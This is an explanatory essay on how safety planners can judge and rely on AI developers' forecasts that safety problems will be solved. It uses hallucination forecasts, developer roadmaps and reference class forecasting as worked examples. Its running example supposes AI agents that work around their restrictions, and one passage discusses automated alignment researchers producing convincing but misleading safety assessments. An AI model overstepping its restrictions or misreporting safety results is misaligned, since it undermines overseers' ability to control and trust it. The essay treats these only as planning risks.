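# How much weight safety planning should give developers' forecasts that problems will be solved

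## What developers forecast and why safety plans depend on it

AI developers often say that a known safety problem in their systems is temporary, or that they expect to solve it by some date. Other people then have to decide how far to rely on that forecast. Suppose a government agency uses AI agents, which carry out long computer tasks by themselves, and finds that the agents occasionally work around their restrictions. An official can fund an independent monitoring team, which would cost $40 million and take eighteen months to hire and equip. The developer tells the official that the problem will be gone in two years. If the developer is right, the team will have only six months of useful work. If the developer is wrong and the official has not funded the team, the agency will still have the problem in two years and will need another eighteen months to set up monitoring.

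The figures are invented, but governments and companies that use AI face decisions of this kind. The monitoring team is a fallback, which is what a plan relies on if the forecast solution does not arrive in time. Safety planning means deciding in advance which protections to build, who pays for them, and what an organisation may do with an AI system before those protections are ready. One developer's plan, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), starts with closed test environments during research, goes on to alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use a model, and ends with protections against misuse after release. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend.

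### Forecasts of solutions and forecasts of capabilities

A solution forecast is a statement that a named technical problem will be solved, or largely solved, by a stated or implied time. A capability forecast is a statement that AI systems will be able to do a named thing by some time. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, makes both kinds in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. Its capability forecast is that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could plausibly fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI itself. The company expects to have met most of its safety goals by then. The goals include two solution forecasts, both with a target date of January 1, 2027. The first is to have a system that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement,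 and the second is to have central records of all critical AI development inside the company, which AI would search for signs of sabotage.

For safety, whether a solution arrives before the capability it is meant for matters more than when either one arrives. If a company gets the capability in February and the monitoring in September, the capability goes unmonitored for seven months. A forecast that puts a capability too early leads people to prepare too soon, which wastes money, while one that puts a solution too early leads them to prepare too late or not at all.

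Anthropic describes its goals as a "forcing function", a way to get many departments to work together. A target date set for this purpose is not quite a prediction either, and may well be earlier than the date the company expects.

Many solution forecasts are vague about timing. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026), an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote that alignment "increasingly looks solvable" and that an automated alignment researcher, a model as good as people at alignment research, is in sight. The post gives no date, but most readers will take it to mean soon. It also includes caveats that are easy to lose in retelling. Leike wrote that being solvable does not make the problem solved, and that today's work is alignment "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Aligning systems whose actions people cannot follow remains "an unsolved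 problem". A planner who turns the post into "solved by 2028" is adding a forecast that Leike did not make.

Leike is also an interested insider, meaning a forecaster who works on the problem and gains if others believe the forecast. The gain may be sales, investment, lighter regulation or the standing of the forecaster's own research programme. Insiders also know things that outsiders do not, and their forecasts differ. Two months before Leike's post, Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, judged current models to be pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). Hubinger's acknowledgements thank Leike for comments, so the two colleagues had discussed the matter and still published quite different outlooks.

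*An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. In a post with the same title, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Pachocki expects AI systems to start improving themselves within a few years and thinks no one is prepared for the consequences. Insiders can also be too pessimistic. Leike recalls that early in 2025 he grew nervous about deceptive behaviour in new models and wrote an internal memo about it that "didn't age well".

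### The inside view and the outside view

An inside view is a forecast based on the details of the case. The engineers in the opening example forecast that they will solve their problem in two years because workarounds fell by half last year and they have two more techniques to try. Leike's optimism is also based on details of this kind. Anthropic tests its models by having one AI agent try to provoke another into misbehaving while a third model judges the result. The Claude models of September and November 2025 each did better on these tests than their predecessors.

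An outside view is a forecast based on how similar cases turned out. To take this view, the official sets aside the engineers' details and asks how often developers who promised a fix within two years delivered one. This requires a reference class, the set of past cases to compare with the new one, such as every public promise by a developer to fix a known failure by a stated time. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. If the official finds twenty such promises and developers kept eight on time, the base rate is 40%.

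The estimate then depends heavily on which reference class the official chooses. The same problem might count as a software fault, the kind companies usually repair on schedule, or as an open research question, the kind that can stay open for decades. These classes will have very different base rates, and the official can't calculate which one to use. The outside view is still worth using because of the planning fallacy, people's tendency to expect their own projects to finish sooner than similar past projects did. Even an engineer who understands every detail of a project can make this mistake.

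Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. Judging calibration therefore requires a record of many forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and people checked, identifies two obstacles to judging forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The report defines AGI as AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The first obstacle is that nobody can score forecasts of an event that has not happened yet. The second is that a forecaster who does well on short, precise questions may do badly on long, vague ones. The second obstacle applies fully to forecasts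 that a problem will be solved. The first applies less, since many of these forecasts concern a particular failure that someone can test for on the due date.

### How a plan comes to lean on a solution forecast

The most familiar way is to put a system into use with a known flaw or an unfinished check and count on the remedy to follow. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of past versions of its roadmap, contains a small example. Under an alignment goal that the company set in February 2026 and retired in October, the officer in charge of its safety policy could, "and usually will", allow staff to start using a new model before its alignment audit was complete, provided that the audit and a second approval followed within a reasonable period. There are sensible reasons for such a rule. Audits take time, and Anthropic warned that applying interpretability techniques, which examine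 a model's inner workings, might take longer than the run-up to a release. But the rule relies on two forecasts, that the audit will finish soon and that it will not find a problem that should have kept the model out of use in the meantime.

A plan can also depend on a forecast by leaving the alternatives unfunded, which is harder to notice because nobody has to announce it. Leike argues that people need only build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, and that this model can then work out how to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people are. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues and published by the UK's AI Security Institute, calls automating alignment research a leading proposal but argues that it could go badly wrong even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. Much of the research consists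 of "fuzzy" tasks, which are hard to supervise, so the automated researchers could produce safety assessments that are convincing but catastrophically misleading.

Leike concedes that Anthropic made little progress on fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite working on them for much of the year. But he argues that progress in many parts of alignment research is measurable, and that models can make up for poor judgement by trying many things and replicating the most interesting results. That may be enough. If it isn't, an organisation that has put its whole budget into the automated researcher will have no alternative, and it may not discover the failure in time because the misleading assessments will look like success.

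Smaller choices of this sort are routine. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of a security project from May 15 to September 30. The project tested how the company would work under extreme precautions, such as networks cut off from the outside. Anthropic wanted to use the resources for general hardening of its systems, where it expected significant progress within months. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible in the next one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". It explained the change publicly and reported in October that it had broadly achieved the project's aims, though it had put little work into the physical security controls. The choice looks reasonable, but it delayed one line of defence because of a forecast about another.

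The third way safety plans come to depend on forecasts is through rules. A developer can promise that once its models reach a certain level of capability, it will go no further without a certain safeguard, even if that safeguard doesn't exist yet. Anthropic did this in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without measures that kept the risk acceptable. This type of rule is a gate, meaning that it permits a step only when stated evidence exists, whatever the date. In practice, a company that adopts a gate expects to have the safeguard ready, because stopping is so expensive. The rule itself doesn't require that forecast, since a developer without the safeguard would simply stop.

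That expectation proved right for one set of safeguards. The policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026) reproduces an October 2024 notice in which the company's teams were still building the protections known as ASL-3, mainly against the misuse of models for weapons and the theft of the models themselves. The policy already required these protections at a set threshold, and they were ready in May 2025, when the company switched them on. The expectation did not hold for the higher levels, which the company had left largely undefined in 2023 and hoped to fill in later, according to its February 2026 announcement of version 3.0 of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It had also hoped that governments would by then be helping with safeguards too difficult for one company. It now thought the strongest measures might prove impossible without collective action, and it replaced the old commitments with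 more modest ones of its own and a set of recommendations for the whole industry.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, worry that dropping the implied promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. On balance, though, they came to support the change. They had always doubted that the company would really pause, the old policy had an escape clause in case competitors did not keep up, and they prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company will not keep. They also relay Anthropic's own argument that the old rule gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger demanding requirements. If that is right, a rule that relies on a hopeful forecast can discourage honest measurement even before the forecast fails.

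OpenAI is also continuing frontier training while the safety documents that would best justify it are still only forecast. In September 2026, its *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, at which OpenAI's own framework requires stronger safeguards. Later that month, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain frontier training runs. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. But the paper called full safety cases "an aspirational north star".

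### Probability and reliance

To make a decision about the monitoring team, the official needs to know how much the plan should depend on the fix, as well as how probable the fix is. The developer cannot answer the first question through laboratory work.

Suppose the official and the head of an advertising firm both accept the same developer's forecast of an 80% chance of a fix within two years. The firm's agents draft slogans, and a person reads each one before it goes out. If the fix is late, people will keep doing so. The agency's agents have access to the benefit records of millions of people, and one bad workaround could expose data that nobody can make private again. An 80% chance is therefore high enough for the firm but may be far too low for the agency. The agency also has to decide today because its monitoring team would take eighteen months to assemble. If that took only two weeks,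 it could wait.

Sarma and colleagues likewise argue that two decision-makers who accept the same AGI forecast may act differently, because they differ in what they value, what they can do and how much risk they will accept. They note that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

They also argue against too much caution, and that argument deserves equal attention. Money spent on a speculative danger is not available for present ones. Badly designed rules favour large companies over small ones, and no one can count the discoveries that researchers never pursued. Planners overlook these harms because they arrive late and are spread across many people, while people can justify almost any expense by appealing to catastrophe. An official who was 99% sure of the fix would have good reason to spend the $40 million in the opening example elsewhere.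 The probability of a fix therefore matters a great deal, but it is only one input to the rule for when to fund a fallback.

Keeping the two questions apart also makes the argument less heated. An official can pay for the monitoring team without accusing the developer of lying, and may even think the developer is probably right. A company can also pay for a solution without relying on it. For example, it can fund security research that is unlikely to succeed and keep all its existing protections in place while it waits.

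A planner judging a solution forecast therefore starts by wording it so that someone can check it. The planner then compares it with similar past projects, the record of insiders in other fields, and AI developers' earlier forecasts. The planner also considers whether the failure shows signs of being temporary, and whether the forecaster's interests may make the forecast less reliable even if inside knowledge makes it more so. The planner uses all of this to estimate a probability, and only then decides what may depend on the forecast.

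## Stating a forecast so that it can be checked

The developer in the opening example told the official that the problem would be gone in two years. Two years later the official might find that the agents work around their restrictions half as often as before, and only on unusual tasks. The developer could call that a success and the official could call it a failure, because they never agreed on what "gone" meant. They needed a resolution criterion, which is the test, fixed in advance, that decides whether a forecast came true. To get from the loose claim to a forecast with such a test, the official has to fill in seven things:

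1. the problem, described so that two people would agree on whether a given case is an example of it
2. the measure, meaning what someone will count and what they will divide it by
3. the threshold that the measure has to reach
4. the conditions of use, such as which product, which tools and which kinds of task
5. the date
6. the probability that the forecaster gives
7. the person or body that decides, and the evidence they will use

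Hallucination, in which a model states a falsehood as fact, is a good problem to practise on because several prominent people made forecasts about it in 2023 with dates that have now passed.

### Tasks, measures and problems

"We will fix hallucinations by next summer" could be a task claim, a measure claim or a problem claim. A task claim says that someone will finish a piece of work, such as a new training method. A measure claim says that a measurement will improve, such as the share of false answers on a test. A problem claim says that hallucinations will no longer be a problem, so that a lawyer could file a brief without checking whether the cases it cites exist.

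A developer can finish the task without improving the measure, since the new method may not work. Even if the measure improves, the problem may remain, because the test may leave out the cases that hurt people or the improvement may be too small. Halving the number of invented court cases, for example, may still leave too many for a judge to accept.

Task claims are the easiest to check and the most within a developer's control. Anthropic's goal of having central records of its critical AI development by January 2027 is largely a task claim. But safety plans usually need the problem claim. The official can do without a monitoring team only if the agents stop working around their restrictions, whatever work the developer has finished by then. The threshold for checking that claim can come from the official's decision. The official works out how rare the workarounds would have to be before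 the agency could safely do without the team, and the forecast is then about whether they will become that rare.

### What the forecasters of 2023 committed themselves to

At a university in New Delhi in June 2023, the computer scientist Ganesh Bagler asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about hallucinations. Bagler had been getting AI systems to invent recipes, where hallucinations are a serious problem. Altman said he thought OpenAI would get the problem to "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", and that by then "we won't still talk about these" (O'Brien, 2023).

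Counted from June 2023, the period ended between December 2024 and June 2025. The first part of Altman's answer could hardly prove false, because he gave no starting figure or target, and a wide range of improvements would count as "much better". Anyone can check his remark that people would no longer talk about hallucinations, but it is probably the part he meant least literally. O'Brien described the whole answer as optimism, "if not an outright commitment".

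Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, predicted in the same month that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Crovitz recounts in *AI gets accurate* that the scientist and author Gary Marcus offered to bet $25,000 against the prediction. According to Marcus, Suleyman defined "largely eliminated" as a model that is still wrong 20% of the time. That definition made the forecast much easier to meet and much less useful to a hospital. It supplied a threshold, which Altman never gave, but left open which questions the 20% referred to and whether "by 2025" meant the start or the end of the year.

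Crovitz, co-chief executive of NewsGuard, which licenses its ratings of news sources to Microsoft, was encouraged by the proposed bet. Crovitz also forecast that 2024 would be the year when models "begin to stop" making things up. It is hard to think of a result that would have proved this false, since a model that invents slightly less has begun to stop. A Fortune headline from April 2024, *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* (2024), is similarly hard to check, because a problem can be solvable for years before anyone solves it.

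The best-known forecast on the other side was no easier to check. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told O'Brien that "This isn't fixable". Bender argued that language models only select plausible next words, so they "only ever make things up" and are right by chance. Bender allowed that developers might tune them to be right more often, but said failures would remain, probably in obscure cases where readers were less likely to notice. Only an error rate of zero could therefore count against the forecast. Someone could, however, test the claim about obscure cases by comparing how often readers catch the errors of old and new models.

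### Filling in the missing parts

People who forecast the end of hallucination define the word in different ways. OpenAI uses it for any plausible but false statement that a model generates. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on the answers to questions, the rules of *[Carlini questions] SOTA AI systems still regularly "hallucinate" incorrect solutions to problems* exclude ordinary mistakes and count only inventions "completely detached from reality", such as a citation of a nonexistent book. A model that gets the year of a battle wrong has hallucinated by OpenAI's definition but not by the Manifold question's.

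The choice of measure matters even more. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a test of 4,326 short questions, each with a single indisputable answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's smaller models on this test. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the other 52%.

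How much better the newer model is depends on the formula. On right answers alone, it is slightly worse. If the measure is wrong answers as a share of all questions, it is 2.9 times better (75% against 26%). As a share of the questions each model tried to answer, the improvement is only 1.4 times (76% against 54%), because the newer model was still wrong more often than right when it did answer. The testing company Artificial Analysis uses another formula in its *AA-Omniscience* test:

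hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This formula leaves out the questions a model gets right, and gives 99% for the older model and 33% for the newer one. A forecast of "half as many hallucinations" would therefore have been right by two of these three error rates and wrong by the third, which measures errors as a share of attempted questions.

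A model can also do well on any of these error rates by declining to answer. The paper behind OpenAI's post notes that a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' test, 1%, but it is a very small model that presumably declined most of the questions. A forecast about hallucination therefore needs a minimum share of right answers as well as a maximum share of wrong ones.

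Conditions of use matter because a model that can search the web will make different errors from one that relies on memory. The Manifold question *Before 2027, will OpenAI release a frontier model...* is a good example of how to specify them. It asks whether such a model will decline at least five SimpleQA questions for every one it gets wrong, and its rules exclude models with access to the internet or a database of facts. It also names a test, a threshold and a date. Its author will resolve it mainly from OpenAI's own results, or from outside ones if OpenAI stops using the test. When the question was written, OpenAI's latest model declined once for every eight wrong answers. Traders later put the chance of reaching five to one at 51%.

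Another Manifold question, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, left the decision to its author's judgement, and traders spent much of the discussion asking what "fixed" meant. One reply indicated that a single prompt that still caused a hallucination would settle the question as No. Another indicated that a reputable report of a 95% reduction would settle it as Yes. The same model could meet both conditions. One trader also asked what baseline the reduction would be measured against.

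The table below rewrites Altman's answer. In the right column, the fivefold cut and the date come from a forecasting question discussed later, and the other entries are illustrations.

| Part | Altman in June 2023 | A version that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | "the hallucination problem" | A false statement of fact in reply to a user |
| Measure | None | Share of replies with a major false claim, and share of factual questions answered correctly |
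| Threshold | "much, much better" | At most a fifth of GPT-4's rate of false claims, with no fall in correct answers |
| Conditions | None | ChatGPT as the public uses it, with web search on, in a random sample of conversations |
| Date | "a year and a half, two years" | June 30, 2025 |
| Probability | "I think" | 80% |
| Who decides | Nobody | An outside tester who can still run the original GPT-4 |

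### How the forecasts turned out

Forecasters on the website Metaculus took up a similar question in the same month. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023) used GPT-4 at its release as the baseline and June 30, 2025 as the deadline. It resolved No. The forecasters' combined probability was still 80% in December 2024, about half a year before the deadline, and fell to 10% by the end. People with no product to sell were therefore also too optimistic about hallucination.

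Forecasters were too pessimistic about a smaller improvement. On the day the question about a fivefold improvement opened, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) posted another, *When will OpenAI release an AI that significantly improves on GPT-4's factual accuracy?* The combined forecast was November 2024, but the answer was May 13, 2024, six months earlier. OpenAI still missed the deadline for making factual accuracy five times better.

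Progress was also uneven. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more* reported that o4-mini, which came out in April 2025, hallucinated in 48% of its responses on an internal OpenAI test about people. That was three times the rate of the earlier o1.

In September 2025, just over two months after the latest date in Altman's forecast, OpenAI called hallucinations "stubbornly hard to fully solve" and explained why. A model first learns by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. Large models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows consistent patterns, but a pet's birthday follows none, so a model can only guess the date if it appeared rarely or never in that text. Later training ought to teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead, but most tests count only right answers. Guessing a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point,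 while answering "I don't know" earns nothing, so developers who want high scores end up with models that guess. OpenAI proposed that the main tests penalise confident errors more heavily than expressions of uncertainty.

Altman's remark that people would stop talking about hallucinations was therefore wrong, and people were still talking about them a year later. In August 2026 the fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several chatbots had given it misinformation about fake images and false claims online, in some cases after it had published corrections.

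The improvement Altman expected did come, though much of it came slightly late. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of results on real ChatGPT conversations, gives the share of responses with at least one major false claim. It was 20.6% for GPT-4o and 22.0% for o3, both available at the Metaculus deadline, and 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking, released in August 2025. That is a fourfold cut from GPT-4o, so a fivefold cut from the original GPT-4 may have come within weeks of the deadline. Planners who could wait a few months would have lost little by relying on Altman's forecast.

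The same figures show how much the outcome of Suleyman's forecast depends on details it didn't specify. With a threshold of 20% of responses in ordinary use, the forecast narrowly failed if "by 2025" meant the start of the year and came true if it meant the end. Measured by the share of individual claims that were false, GPT-4o was already well below the threshold, at 12.9%. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini still got 26% of the questions wrong, so it missed the threshold whichever date was meant.

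Models have improved a lot since then. When Artificial Analysis launched its test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The best net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 4.8. By September 2026 it was 44. The company then switched to a harder set of questions, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11% on the new set. These figures imply that the model got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and gave a partial answer or none to the rest. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a hallucination rate of 4%.

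These results count against part of Bender's argument. If models were right only by chance, they could not decline most of the questions they would otherwise get wrong. But Bender also said the problem was a mismatch between the technology and its proposed uses, and that still fairly describes some uses. OpenAI replies that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer, though it accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%. A model that declines a third of expert questions may suit a researcher who can look up the answers to those questions, but it may not suit a patient who needs an answer and cannot tell which replies are among the 5% that are wrong.

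### Keeping the definition still

The definitions used in a forecast often change later, for good reasons. Tests become less useful as models improve, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI progress is outpacing the evaluations meant to measure it. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. If someone had already forecast a particular score for the end of the year, that score became harder to reach.

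A new test can also make a model look better. OpenAI's chart gave gpt-5-thinking a rate of 4.5% for individual false claims. In later results for GPT-5.2, as reported by Aigazine, the rate for GPT-5 Thinking was 1.1%. This would look like a fourfold improvement in the same model, but the share of its responses with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) used conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and warned that the results were not rates for ordinary use. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor on this test, but the result cannot be added to the earlier series.

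The wording of a forecast can also change. *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?*, another Manifold question, was clarified by its creator in May 2025 to cover the whole product, including web search, and not just the language model. This reading is sensible because people use the whole product, but it makes a Yes more likely. Critics can also make a definition harder to meet. One trader on the 2025 question complained that even if models were right 99% of the time, Marcus would still produce an example of a failure.

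The best protection is to write down all seven parts before the work starts and give a dated copy to someone outside the developer. The parties should also agree on what happens if the test becomes too easy or disappears, such as using a named replacement or declaring the forecast void. If they change the test, the tester should run the old and new models on both versions to show how much of the difference in scores comes from the questions. This requires access to the old model, which a developer may otherwise withdraw. Keeping some questions private also helps, in case developers train on the public ones. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on its public and private questions and found an average difference of only 0.2 points.

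If the parties revise the wording anyway, they can score the forecast on both the original and the revised version. If a forecaster is vague, offering a bet may help, as it did when Marcus offered one, because people want to know exactly what they would have to pay for.

For the official, the forecast might read: "By December 1, 2028, agents doing the agency's ordinary benefit work will get around a restriction in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, while completing at least as many tasks as they do now. An evaluator paid by the agency will use a random sample of tasks to decide whether this has happened. The developer puts the probability at 80%." The evaluator also has to be able to check enough tasks to test the threshold. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the evaluator would have to check about 30,000 tasks and find no workarounds. A threshold of 1 in a million would require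 checking about three million tasks. A random sample would not be enough if someone were deliberately trying to make the agents misbehave.

The developer may object to some of these numbers, and the official can negotiate. If the developer will not agree to any numbers, the official should treat the original statement as an aim and leave it out of the estimate.

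## Estimating delay from similar past projects

The official now has a forecast that can be proved wrong. Its date, December 1, 2028, is about 24 months away, and the developer gives it a probability of 80%. The developer's engineers reached both the date and the probability by thinking about their own project. Psychologists have studied estimates of this kind for about fifty years and have found that they are usually too early. Planners of railways, roads and computer systems have used that finding to develop a way to correct them.

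### The planning fallacy

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977). They observed that scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even when they have missed many earlier schedules. Wishful thinking explains some of this, but people often make the error even when they are penalized for underestimating.

Planners underestimate delays partly because they overlook how small risks add up. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each of these is likely, so a planner who checks them one by one feels safe. But if ten independent things each have a 95% chance of going right, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%. Adding some slack rarely fixes this, according to Kahneman and Tversky, because people start from their original figure and adjust it too little.

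In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students in the last semester of an honours thesis to predict when they would finish it. Each student gave a best guess, a date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and a date if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The best guesses averaged 33.9 days away, the optimistic dates 27.4 and the worst-case dates 48.6. The course coordinator's records showed that the students took 55.5 days on average, about a week longer than the average worst-case forecast. Fewer than a third finished by their best guess.

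The guesses were still useful, because students who predicted later dates tended to finish later. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match. It therefore makes more sense for a planner to lengthen the estimates than to discard them.

In a second study, of ordinary coursework, students were on average 74% sure they would finish by the time they predicted, but 37% did. Telling some of them in advance that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference. *Backward planning*, a later paper on the same bias, reports that researchers have found people underestimate how long a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks will take.

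### Why people set past delays aside

In a classroom survey, the students said they had finished about two thirds of their earlier projects later than expected. To find out why knowing this didn't help, Buehler and colleagues had 78 students think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts were about plans for doing the work, and 3% were about things that might go wrong. Only 7% were about past projects, mostly successful ones.

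The students also explained their past delays in ways that made the delays look irrelevant. They attributed their own missed predictions to causes that were more temporary and more specific to the one task than the causes they gave for a friend's delay. A developer can likewise say that last year's fix slipped because a senior researcher left and a data centre opened late, and that neither will happen again. Both explanations may be true, but something else can go wrong this year.

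In another experiment, students who recalled their earlier assignments just before predicting were nearly as optimistic as students who did not. The average bias disappeared only among students who also had to work out when they would finish if they behaved as usual, and describe how that might happen. Their predictions were still no more accurate, missing by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 days for students who were not asked to recall anything. The average bias disappeared because more of them were too pessimistic, which offset those who were still too optimistic.

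Outside observers made the opposite mistake. Buehler and colleagues gave other students information about one of the people doing the assignment and asked when that person would finish. The observers guessed 1.7 days too late on average, while the people doing the work had guessed 1.3 days too early. The observers thought more about past delays and possible obstacles but were no more accurate overall. An official who simply distrusts the developer may therefore be just as wrong as the developer.

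Outsiders are not always more pessimistic than the people doing the work. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews a trial by the research organisation METR in which 16 experienced programmers expected AI tools to cut their working time by 24%. The tools, which are now old, made them 19% slower. Economists and machine-learning experts outside the trial were further off, forecasting cuts of 39% and 38% respectively. In a different trial, with a small standard programming task, an AI assistant made people 56% faster, but they estimated their gain at only about 35%.

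### Reference class forecasting step by step

The observers lacked a count of how such projects had turned out. Reference class forecasting supplies one, and corrects a new estimate using the distribution of errors in estimates for similar past projects. Kahneman and Tversky described the idea, and Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned it into a working procedure for governments. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) explains the procedure for transport projects.

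The first step is to choose a class of past projects broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough that its members resemble the new case. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, suggest a minimum of 20 to 30 projects. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes the choice as partly an art and identifies finding projects with valid data as the hardest part of the work.

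When projects seem too different to compare, Kahneman and Tversky recommend comparing a different quantity, such as the percentage by which each overran its schedule. The months it takes to build a bridge and to write a tax system have little in common, but both projects had a promised date and an actual one, and the percentage overrun depends on how realistic the planners were. Asking people for a percentage also makes them think of other projects, whereas asking for months makes them focus on the details of this one.

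The second step is to build the distribution of errors. For each past project, the planner calculates

schedule overrun = actual duration ÷ estimated duration − 1

and sorts the results from smallest to largest. Half the projects had an overrun at or below the median, and 80% had one at or below the 80th percentile. The Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) gives these figures for several classes, counting from the point at which someone decided to go ahead:

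| Class | Projects | Median overrun | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 133 | 20% | 61% |
| Roads | 340 | 11% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 4% | 40% |
| Buildings | 112 | 5% | 68% |
| IT, worldwide | 1,318 | 0% | 58% |
| IT, UK only | 36 | 51% | 140% |

About half of the IT projects worldwide finished on time or early. The danger is mostly in the minority of projects of each type that ran very late, which a planner who looked only at the median would miss. Overruns were also larger when planners made their estimates earlier in the project. This matters for AI because a developer may forecast a solution before anyone has settled on a method.

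The third step is to place the case in the distribution, by asking whether it is more or less risky than the others. Kahneman and Tversky give a formula for this. An expert makes an intuitive estimate, and the planner moves it towards the average of the class:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between such estimates and what later happened. Their example is a publisher who expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies when similar novels average 4,000. If the publisher's past judgements have an r of 0.6, the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800. If those judgements had been uncorrelated with sales, r would be 0 and the best estimate for every such novel would be 4,000.

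An expert may object that this formula almost never predicts an exceptional result, and AI developers often believe that their own results will be exceptional. Kahneman and Tversky accept the objection but reply that a fallible forecaster can identify a few real exceptions only by wrongly labelling many ordinary cases as exceptional too.

The last step is to adjust the developer's estimate. Suppose that the official has found a class whose median overrun is 50% and whose 80th percentile is 150%. These figures are invented, though they are close to those for UK IT projects. The developer's estimate is 24 months, so:

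- 24 × 1.5 = 36 months, the time within which half of such projects would finish
- 24 × 2.5 = 60 months, the time within which 80% would finish

The developer's 80% date therefore moves from December 2028 to December 2031, and the 50% date is December 2029. If the engineers have good reasons to expect no overrun, and forecasts based on such reasons have had a correlation (r) of 0.4 with actual overruns, the estimate can be adjusted. Assuming that 50% is also the average overrun for the class, the formula gives an expected overrun of 50% + 0.4 × (0% − 50%) = 30%, for a total duration of about 31 months.

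The choice between the two dates depends on the decision. According to Flyvbjerg, the median suits an investor with many projects, where savings on some can pay for overruns on others. For a single large project, the UK's transport department was typically willing to accept a 20% risk of overrun, which means using the 80th percentile.

The official should probably use the later dates in the agency's plan but keep the target in the developer's contract at 24 months, because people may take longer when they are given more time. In the computer assignment, students with a one-week deadline took 4.3 days on average, while students with a two-week deadline took 9.1 days to do the same work. Flyvbjerg reports a similar worry in construction, that people spend a reserve because it is there.

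### The Treasury's uplifts

The UK government has used corrections like this since the early 2000s. HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*, a supplement to its guidance on judging spending proposals, lists standard percentage increases, called uplifts, for officials who lack better data. For equipment and development projects, which include software and "leading edge" work, the uplifts are as high as 54% for duration and 200% for cost. The 54% uplift would extend the developer's 24 months to about 37. These figures are the average past overruns for projects at an early stage of approval, so a project can easily exceed them, even though the guidance calls them upper bounds.

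Officials start with the full uplift and reduce it as they deal with the known causes of delay. In the Treasury's example, the planners of a specialist hospital expect the work to take 28 months. The full uplift of 39% raises this to about 39 months. They hire experienced contractors, reuse a proven design and survey the site, which removes about 24% of the uplift and brings the estimate down to 36.3 months. The Treasury allows a reduction only when there is clear and tangible evidence for it, and wants someone independent to verify that evidence.

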